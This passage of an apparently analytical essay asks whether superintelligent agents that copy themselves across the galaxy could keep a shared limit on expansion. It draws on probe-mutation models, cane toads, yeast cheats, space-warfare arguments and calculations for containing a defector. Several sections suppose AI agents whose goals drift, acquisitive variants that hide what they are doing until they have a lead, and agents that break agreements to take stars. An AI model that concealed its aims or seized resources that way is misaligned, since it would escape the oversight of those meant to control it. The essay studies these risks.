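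Agents that cared about their goals would have an even stronger reason to copy themselves exactly than the replicators in these models did. Most random errors in the models were also harmful. In Hintze's simplest replicator, between 14 and 15 of every 20 offspring were perfect copies, and none of the others could reproduce. Random damage to a superintelligent agent would probably also break it far more often than it would produce a capable agent that wanted to expand.

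However, a population that copies itself perfectly can't improve, because it never changes. Hintze also used text generated by a larger model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to train a successor. After two billion tokens (pieces of text), the successor had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. It kept more of the facts its parent predicted most confidently and did worst on text unlike what its parent usually wrote. If agents trained their successors this way, a rule that seldom came up, such as what to do at the edge of a treaty zone, might be among the first to be lost. A superintelligent agent would have better methods, but it would need to check the rare cases deliberately.

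### Mutant probes in published models

Astronomers have studied mutation in self-replicating probes to explain why none seem to have reached the solar system. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build such probes, because mutants might multiply out of control. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), Wiley replies that engineers could prevent faulty copies from starting, perhaps with only a checksum, a short number used to detect changes in a file.

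Wiley also compares the risk with cancer. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, while visiting every star in the galaxy would take only about 10^11 replications. Even if probes were no more reliable than cells, he reasons, visiting every star would carry about one hundred-thousandth of a single person's risk of cancer. That comparison works for simple probes that copy themselves once per star. An agent that made 100,000 copies of itself in every star system would have as many chances to go wrong as a body does. If the number of copies doubled every ten days, making them would take less than six months.

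Other models assume a mutation that makes some probes stop recognising the originals as their own kind and start taking them apart for materials. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) simulates these predators and their prey around 500 connected stars. The predators can reproduce only by consuming prey, so they run short of food when they consume too many. With the paper's main settings, the equations balance at about 1,000 originals and 430 predators per star. Without predators, each star could support 20,000 originals.

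Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think that predators would also go on mining asteroids, since the originals were built to do that. If *x* is the number of originals and *y* the number of predators, their model is

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

The originals multiply at rate α, lose members to predators at a rate set by β, and mutate into predators at rate *B*. Predators gain from eating originals at a rate set by δ, die at rate γ, and reproduce from ordinary materials at rate *A*. As long as *A* is larger than γ, the predators keep multiplying and the originals die out. In the main example, predators living on asteroids alone would grow at 0.75 per unit of time, more slowly than the originals at 0.99, but they still replace the originals because they can eat them. The mutation rate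 hardly matters, since the originals disappear even if *B* is zero and the mutation happened only once.

This is a problem for a founder that relies on making mutations rare. But the model doesn't include distance, so every predator can reach every original. Wiley argues that real predators could not catch the original probes at the frontier, because the originals leave each star as fast as they can and the predators also have to stop to reproduce. The originals might then disappear from the interior but continue to lead the expansion. The model also assumes that predators gain by attacking, which would be false if defence had the advantage.

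Chen and colleagues warn against one safeguard, a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering materials once it has changed too much. If the same system controlled both foraging and the recognition of other probes, one mutation might damage both and produce a predator that lived only on the originals. They worry that this would slow the spread of probes, but they accept mutants replacing the originals as long as something keeps spreading. A founder that cared about its goals would probably prefer slower spread to replacement by mutants.

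None of these models includes restraint, so they don't show whether an agent that merely claimed more stars would win. That depends as much on where a variant arises as on how often. Each of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars is first settled at the frontier, and each of these settlements is a chance for a variant to arise with empty space ahead of it. Many of these chances would come too late to matter. If settlers spread from the centre of a flat galaxy at a steady speed, half of them would come in the last 30 per cent of the journey. A variant that arose 1,000 light years behind the frontier, with the 1 per cent speed advantage of the earlier example, would not catch up before the frontier reached the edge of the galaxy.

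### Toads at the invasion front

Biologists can watch selection at a moving frontier. Cane toads have been spreading in Australia since people introduced them in 1935. By the mid-2000s, the front was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in areas the toads had colonised earlier. *Eco-evolutionary feedback during range expansions* (Korolev, Datta and Gore, 2014) gives the toads as an example of how the evolution of faster dispersal speeds up an invasion.

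The fastest toads in each generation reach new ground first. They breed with each other there, and some of their young are faster still. This sorting happens even if fast toads have no more offspring than slow ones, because the slow ones have not reached the front. Fast toads may also have more offspring, because the front has food and few competitors.

The toads show that the process Hanson describes at the leading edge of settlement can happen in a living population, and quickly. It started from existing differences in how far the toads moved, without any new mutation. A founder's identical copies wouldn't have such differences at first. Once they did, copying would pass them on more faithfully than breeding does, because an agent that copies itself doesn't mix its traits with a partner's.

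### Yeast that outran its cheats

Experiments with yeast suggest the opposite. Yeast cells make an enzyme called invertase, which splits table sugar into simpler sugars that they can eat more easily. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that because this happens near the cell wall, a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it splits, and the rest drifts to its neighbours. Biologists call a cell that makes no invertase a cheat, because it can eat its neighbours' sugar without the effort of making the enzyme.

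*A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* reports both a disadvantage and a benefit of making the enzyme that splits table sugar. Where there was no table sugar to split, making the enzyme was pure waste, and cheats had a 4 per cent advantage over producers. But when each type grew alone on table sugar, producers doubled 0.56 times an hour and cheats 0.46 times. If those rates lasted a day, a colony of producers would end up about five times as large as a colony of cheats that started at the same size.

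Which effect wins depends on which types live next to each other. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and Mack (2013) engineered producer and cheat strains of yeast to play a prisoner's dilemma and marked each with a different fluorescent colour. Without expansion, the cheats won. In colonies that spread outward, only the few cells at the edge founded each new strip, so chance soon left most stretches of the edge with only one type, and the colonies separated into coloured sectors. The producers' sectors then grew faster and overtook the cheats' sectors.

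Datta, Korolev and colleagues, in *Range expansions favor the evolution of cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, found the same benefit in yeast spreading through connected populations. Cooperators became more common at the front and could also "outrun" a wave of cheats invading from behind.

These results are not universal. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues grew bacteria that cooperate to swarm across a surface. Cheats took hold during repeated rounds of expansion on a solid surface but not in well-mixed liquid. Expansion prolonged the swarming, which probably gave the cheats more to exploit. The benefit may also be temporary, because cooperators might win only while there is empty space. *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* raises this objection,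 then describes a model in which cooperators last longer because groups of selfish individuals die and leave new gaps. A star system whose owner has died might provide such a gap, unless it has been burned for fuel.

It is also unclear how common such cheats are outside laboratories. *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) examined 110 wild strains and found that every one made invertase. That could mean that cheats fail in nature, or that sharing sugar matters less there than on a laboratory plate.

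### Two kinds of cooperation

Expansion favours whatever moves the front forward, so the toad and yeast results are consistent. Long legs help the individual toad, while making invertase feeds the whole patch of yeast. When most of the patch are producers, the benefit goes mostly to other producers and their patch grows faster.

Leaving stars unclaimed doesn't speed up the agent that does it, and it doesn't help its neighbours expand unless they want to take those stars. A colony of acquisitive agents would grow quickly by itself, unlike a colony of yeast cheats, which grows slowly because it has no producers to live on, so the toads are a better comparison here than the yeast.

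The yeast is the better guide to cooperation that helps agents expand, such as sharing star maps, pooling engine designs or not sending two probes to the same star. Space may suit this cooperation even better than a laboratory plate does, because if a single probe founds each colony, every colony starts with only one type and cheats can't settle among cooperators at first. But distance doesn't protect broadcasts in this way. An agent could cheat, as some yeast do, by listening to everyone's engine designs and sending none of its own, and its neighbours would need to encrypt their broadcasts to exclude it. Expansion could therefore favour lineages that cooperate closely with their own kind and still take every star they can reach, much like the threads in Hanson's model.

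### What would settle the question

Unlike toads and yeast, a founder could foresee how selection would change its copies, and it might fix their goals, test every redesign or stop expanding before differences built up. This foresight weakens the biological evidence most for agents with one origin and a shared plan. The evidence is weakened much less for agents with separate origins, because an acquisitive agent can also plan and might hide what it was doing until it had a lead.

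The most useful number would be the chance that an agent's goals change when it founds a new colony or redesigns itself. For a galaxy to be settled with probably no acquisitive variant, that chance would have to be below about one in 100 billion per new star. Experimenters could give lineages of AI systems a rule that slows their growth, let each generation train or rewrite the next, and measure how long the rule lasts with and without competition. Hintze's lineages come close to this, but they are far too simple to check their own offspring. An experiment with a million generations could show that the chance was too high but not that it was as low as one in 100 billion, so a founder would also need proofs about how its successors would behave.

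The probe models leave out most of what a better model would include. Such a model would put agents at real distances from each other, let them redesign themselves, and let neighbours inspect and repair each other. It would then vary how much restraint slows an agent and how often goals change, to find the values at which restrained agents stop occupying the frontier.

Astronomers could also find a settled region. If one civilisation had spread across many galaxies but left some reachable stars untouched throughout, that would be good evidence that restraint can survive expansion. Stripped stars near the edge of such a region would support Hanson's view, though a patient civilisation might leave the same traces if it were expanding quickly now to use resources later.

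## Whether distant agents could stop one that breaks the agreement

To stop an agent that breaks an agreement, its neighbours have to see the breach, reach the offender and be strong enough to hurt it. Light delay slows the first two steps. Whether they are strong enough depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space, and the most detailed argument about that concerns war between whole galaxies.

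In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge (2025) imagines Andromeda attacking the Milky Way. Each side controls all of its galaxy's energy, neither has more than ten times the other's resources, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to spend far more mass and energy than the defender, that the war would last millions or billions of years, and that both sides would end up permanently poorer. An attacker might still go to war out of ideological hatred, or because the defender was young and unprepared.

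### Three ways to attack a galaxy

Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis in a video essay for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes three weapons. One is the laser, which gives no warning because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. Wiblin estimates that lasers across a galaxy could together deliver 10^35 watts to a planet-sized target, which would break Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second.

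An agent in Andromeda aiming a beam at a habitat in our galaxy would see the habitat as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. If the habitat changed its speed by one kilometre per second in the meantime, it could be nearly 17 light years from where the agent expected it. A beam wide enough to cover that whole region would be about a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

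The second weapon is a projectile that flies at close to the speed of light and can steer towards its target. At 90 per cent of light speed, it would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss with a small push to the side, without having to destroy it.

Invasion ships have the hardest task because they have to carry enough fuel to stop. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge points out that braking also reveals them, because their exhaust points straight at the defender, probably for thousands of years.

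Wiblin advises defenders to take the hydrogen out of their stars and spread it among billions of moving habitats. He quotes Millidge's remark that attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". He also advises defenders to build sensor networks far outside the galaxy and hide enough weapons to hit back after a surprise attack.

### Objections from physics

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, concentrates on the lasers. Every beam spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is

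*r* = 1.22λ*L*/*D*,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *L* is the distance and *D* is the width of the mirror. The table uses infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre.

| Distance | Spot radius from a mirror 1,000 km wide | Mirror width for a spot radius of 300 km |
|---|---|---|
| 50 light years | 580 km | 1,900 km |
| 2.5 million light years | 29 million km | 96 million km |

The critique says the mirror needed to focus a beam between galaxies would be at least 10^14 metres wide, but its own formula gives 96 million kilometres, less than a thousandth of that. This is still nearly two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The beam's spread matters less to an attacker with a galaxy's energy than the critique suggests. If 10^35 watts arrived in a spot with a radius of 29 million kilometres, the part that hit Earth would still break it apart in about half a day.

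Another objection in the critique is that lasers scattered across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because a signal would take up to 100,000 years to reach them all. But they could fire on a schedule set long before, which would let them hit stars and planets but not follow a moving target.

Deflecting a projectile may also take a lot of energy. The critique's example weighs a million tonnes and approaches at 90 per cent of light speed. To make it miss a target by 100 kilometres, lasers that started work when it was one light hour away would have about 4,000 seconds to give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second. The critique estimates that this would take 10^20 joules, but the attacker would have used about a million times as much, 10^26 joules, on the launch.

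The figure of 4,000 seconds also depends on the defender having outposts near the projectile's path. If the defender watched only from the target, light from the projectile at a distance of one light hour would arrive when the projectile had already covered 90 per cent of that distance. The defender's laser beam would meet the projectile about 210 seconds before impact, so the push would have to be 19 times as strong. The defender would still use only about one 60,000th as much energy as the attacker.

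Some of the other objections help the attacker. A ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between the stars, though Millidge replies that the drag would make the ship glow in every direction. Dispersed habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, so they can't hide, but they can keep moving. The critique's best objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, but the critique accepts that defence probably has the advantage between galaxies.

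### Between neighbouring stars

Most of this advantage comes from distance, but the agents that would have to enforce an agreement within one galaxy are much closer together. If a projectile travels 50 light years at 90 per cent of light speed, its target has 5.6 years between seeing the launch and being hit. At 99 per cent, the warning is six months. A laser at that distance needs a mirror only 1,900 kilometres wide to make a 300-kilometre spot. The full output of one Sun-like star could break up a planet like Earth in about a week.

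Moving habitats would be much safer than planets even at this range. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be 3 billion kilometres from its expected position 100 years later. A star's whole output, spread over that region, would be about 1 per cent as bright as sunlight.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates how dangerous an ordinary starship would be to a civilisation confined to planets. One tonne travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, or about half the world's nuclear arsenal. At 99 per cent of light speed, it carries 20 times the energy of that arsenal. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble would spot a simple probe approaching at 12 per cent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

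In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that attackers would have the advantage in a war between stars. They could come from any direction, or creep into the target's outer system and divert comets towards its planets. Blowing up a comet would not help much, because the same mass would keep coming, and lasers dug into its surface could shoot back. Accelerating Halley's Comet to half the speed of light would take about two hours of the Sun's total output, if an attacker could capture all of it. Gwern concedes that defenders can dig deeper, carry more armour and get rid of heat more easily, and isn't sure which side has the advantage overall.

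Gwern also doubts that retaliation would deter anyone, because a victim might not know whom to blame. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to its makers from its fallout, but a comet from the victim's own system would hold no clue to who sent it. An attacker could also use a comet stolen from a third party. Identifying the culprit is much easier when the offence is taking stars, because whoever took them is living there.

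Korhonen draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War. An attacker could never be certain of destroying every weapon on the other side. The victim would also not need to keep its forces ready to fire immediately, because any reply would take decades to arrive anyway. That makes unprovoked attacks unlikely, but it also means that a defector with a few hidden weapons could deter its neighbours from punishing it.

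### A breach 50 light years away

Suppose an agent at the edge of settled space breaks a limit on expansion. The nearest agent able to respond is 50 light years behind it, and all the stars on the other side are unclaimed. The defector sends out probes in year 0, and its territory grows outwards at an average of half the speed of light, counting stops. The neighbour responds as soon as it detects the launch, with ships and probes that travel at 90 per cent of light speed. The figures in the last column are based on a density of about four stars per 1,000 cubic light years, as there are near the Sun.

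| Event | Year | Defector's reach | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probes leave | 0 | 0 light years | 0 |
| The neighbour sees them leave | 50 | 25 light years | 130 |
| A warning or a laser beam arrives | 100 | 50 light years | 1,000 |
| The first ships arrive | 106 | 53 light years | 1,200 |
| The neighbour's probes catch up with the defector's | 238 | 119 light years | 14,000 |

The last row matters most if defence has the advantage, because the neighbour can then contain the defector without conquering it. It sends its own probes past the defector and occupies the stars ahead. Let *d* be the distance between the two agents, *u* the speed of the neighbour's probes and *v* the speed of the defector's expansion. The defector can get no farther than

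*vd*(1 + *u*)/(*u* − *v*)

before the neighbour's probes overtake it. This distance is proportional to *d*, so the number of stars lost grows with the cube of *d*. If the neighbour were only 5 light years away, the defector would get 12 light years and about 14 stars.

Containment fails if the defector's probes are as fast as its neighbour's, because *u* − *v* is then zero and the neighbour never catches up. If dust and radiation impose the same top speed on everyone, as Sandberg expects, an agent that planned its breach would launch at that speed and keep its head start permanently. It would lose that lead only if its probes had to stop and rebuild along the way while its pursuers flew on without stopping.

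The neighbour might also fail to notice the launch. A rocket flying away from settled space is easy to see because its exhaust points back towards the neighbours, but a sail pushed by a narrow laser beam might be much harder to spot. If the neighbour noticed 50 years late, the defector could take about 45,000 stars instead of 14,000.

Whether a neighbour could capture the defector's colonies depends on how long they have had to build defences before its ships arrive. A colony 5 light years beyond the defector's home star would have had about 100 years to prepare, while one 100 light years out would have had only 17. If a new colony needs 50 years to build solid defences, the neighbour could still take everything beyond about 62 light years, leaving the defector with around 2,000 stars. The vulnerability of young civilisations that Millidge warns about therefore helps the enforcers, provided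 they act quickly. However, a superintelligent agent might fortify a star in much less than 50 years, which would let the defector keep more of its colonies.

Even successful containment defeats a rule that was meant to keep those stars unsettled, because the neighbour has to occupy them.

### A shield for both sides

A defence advantage mostly helps restrained agents, because it lets them live safely beside acquisitive neighbours, as Assadi argues. But it equally protects a defector that has already taken what it wanted.

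Suppose that taking a fortified star requires 1,000 times the resources needed to hold it, and that every loyal agent will spend 1 per cent of its resources on punishment. Overcoming one defector of equal size that put everything into defence would then require 100,000 loyal agents. With one agent at every star on the settled side, the farthest of those 100,000 would be about 230 light years away. Its ships would arrive some 480 years after the breach, and by then the defector could have reached 117,000 stars.

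A larger alliance doesn't help, because its most distant members hear the news later and have farther to travel. At these speeds, the defector holds slightly more stars than the alliance when the last ships arrive, however large the alliance is. The allies' best chance is to attack early with whatever is close by.

If distant agents can't conquer one that breaks the agreement, they can only refuse to trade with it, share nothing with it and block its path. Those penalties may well be smaller than a gain that lasts as long as the stars do. If so, even a perfectly patient agent would break the agreement.

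Wiblin expects each galaxy to stay with whoever settles it first. He reasons that even an agent that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by defending its own galaxy than by invading another. He therefore thinks the relatively short period of settlement will decide who owns what. The takeover argument would still mostly hold in this peaceful future, because acquisitive agents could reach most of the empty stars first.

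If attack has the advantage instead, loyal agents can punish a defector, but the defector can also destroy them. Everyone then has a reason to strike first, and in Fearon's analysis that can leave no bargain that both sides would keep. An agreement would be most likely to hold in a middle case, where established agents are hard to conquer but new colonies are easy to remove.

### If a single failure is enough

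Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that one rogue settlement could ruin the future of all the others. Stone accepts that war has usually favoured the defender, but points out that nuclear weapons could destroy a country in perhaps an hour, though it takes centuries to build one. Stone expects that some weapons at the limits of technology will defeat any defence. Candidates include self-replicating machines that hunt down life, vacuum decay, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

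If that is right, spreading out increases the danger instead of protecting against it, because every new settlement is another place where someone could set off the disaster. Others have since named this idea the vulnerable universe hypothesis. If each of 100 million independent star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off the disaster each year, the risk to the galaxy is one in 10,000 a year, which gives it an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years.

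Stone concludes that the disaster would eventually be almost certain. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but a civilisation might get better at reducing it. If the risk in this example halved every 1,000 years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13 per cent. The calculation also treats the star systems as independent. Copies that share a founder's aims might all refuse to build such a weapon, though a shared fault could make them all fail.

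One reader of Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the threats either can be defended against, as self-replicating probes can, or depend on doubtful physics. Another pointed out that probes flying apart at close to light speed might put some settlements permanently out of danger. Vacuum decay spreads no faster than light, so the expansion of space would eventually carry distant galaxies out of its reach. A disaster could then destroy most, but not all, of what a civilisation had built.

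The self-replicating machines seem the easiest of these threats to stop in a settled region, where they would meet established defences on arrival. They would be far more dangerous if they started in empty space and multiplied unobserved for centuries. An agreement to leave many stars unclaimed would provide such space unless someone watched it.

Punishment would be useless against vacuum decay, because nobody would be left to carry it out. Neighbours might also hesitate to punish an agent that could threaten to trigger it. The only protection would be to prevent the attempt where it happened, as Forethought's nightwatchmen are supposed to do. Stone wants such a system of government in place before the first interstellar mission leaves, and admits that some of its requirements "basically describe God". One reader answered that humanity would almost certainly have built a superintelligence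 by then, and that it could govern every settlement from the start. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before a superintelligence existed, and that its settlers might resist an AI's rule when it caught up with them.

### Torres against Ćirković

Two writers disagree about whether settled space would be peaceful. In a 2018 Nautilus article, Phil Torres argues that settlers around different stars would diverge in body, mind and belief until they could no longer understand each other. Each group would arm to protect itself, and its neighbours would think it was preparing to attack and arm in turn. Political scientists call this spiral the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

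On Earth, governments prevent most violence between neighbours. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a ruler with this power a Leviathan. Torres thinks light delay rules out a Leviathan in space. The planet Gliese 581 d, for example, is 20.4 light years away. A ship that left for it in 2018 at a quarter of light speed would arrive in about 2100, and Earth would find out in about 2120. Delays that long would make a police force useless. Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either, because with billions of possible culprits, victims wouldn't know whom to strike back at.

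Torres concludes that when it comes to settling space, "the longer the delay, the better", a line from a longer paper quoted in John Danaher's blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). Danaher replies that the argument shows only that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolation should make war rarer, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about. This is convincing for settled stars, but two colonies on either side of an unclaimed region do share a resource.

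The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković rejects the whole Hobbesian picture in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He regards human aggression as a product of natural selection and expects digital minds to leave it behind. He thinks that unless one side had far better technology, the defenders of a star system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. They could also destroy whatever the invaders had come to steal. An agent that wanted more resources would always have easier targets, since about a billion stars would still be undefended even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of the galaxy.

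Ćirković also considers some of the weapons in Torres's scenarios to be fantasy. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This is a good objection to a weapon that must supply all the energy itself, but not to a small trigger that sets off a self-sustaining process such as vacuum decay. He dismisses vacuum decay separately, as pure speculation.

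Ćirković makes the better case about conquest, at least over long distances. His argument about human aggression is weaker, because neither the security dilemma nor Fearon's commitment problem requires aggressive instincts.

The undefended stars Ćirković describes would give agents less reason to fight each other, but an acquisitive agent would take them, which is the relevant worry for an agreement about expansion. He remarks that an agent devoted to building spaceships would quickly defeat one devoted to paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. That is selection among agents, which he expects digital minds to escape. So he could be right that there would be little war, but restrained agents could still end up with a small share of the stars.

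### Numbers that would decide it

Millidge and his critic work with a distance of 2.5 million light years, but the distances that matter most here are shorter, because an agent would usually have to deal with neighbours 5 to 50 light years away. Neither side has calculated the resources that attack and defence would require at that range. A useful study would model a well-prepared alliance fighting one new defector there, instead of two equal galaxies fighting each other. It would vary the time a colony needs to fortify itself and compare it with the time the nearest loyal agent needs to arrive. At 90 per cent of light speed, that agent would arrive about 2.1 years after the breach for every light year between them.

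The top speed of a probe matters just as much. If enforcers can travel noticeably faster than a defector can expand, they can contain it, and a dense network of watchful neighbours would limit the damage to a handful of stars. If everyone's probes have the same top speed, enforcers can stop a breach only before the defector's probes leave. Long before anyone builds a starship, engineers could learn a good deal about this speed limit by measuring how well shields and sails survive dust impacts at high speed.

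Stone's worst case depends on whether vacuum decay is possible and, if it is, how much energy would trigger it. Nobody knows yet, but better measurements and theories of particle physics should eventually settle both questions. If a single star's output were enough, nearly every settlement would need an enforcer on site, but if it took a whole galaxy's output, neighbours would have a long time to notice someone gathering the energy.
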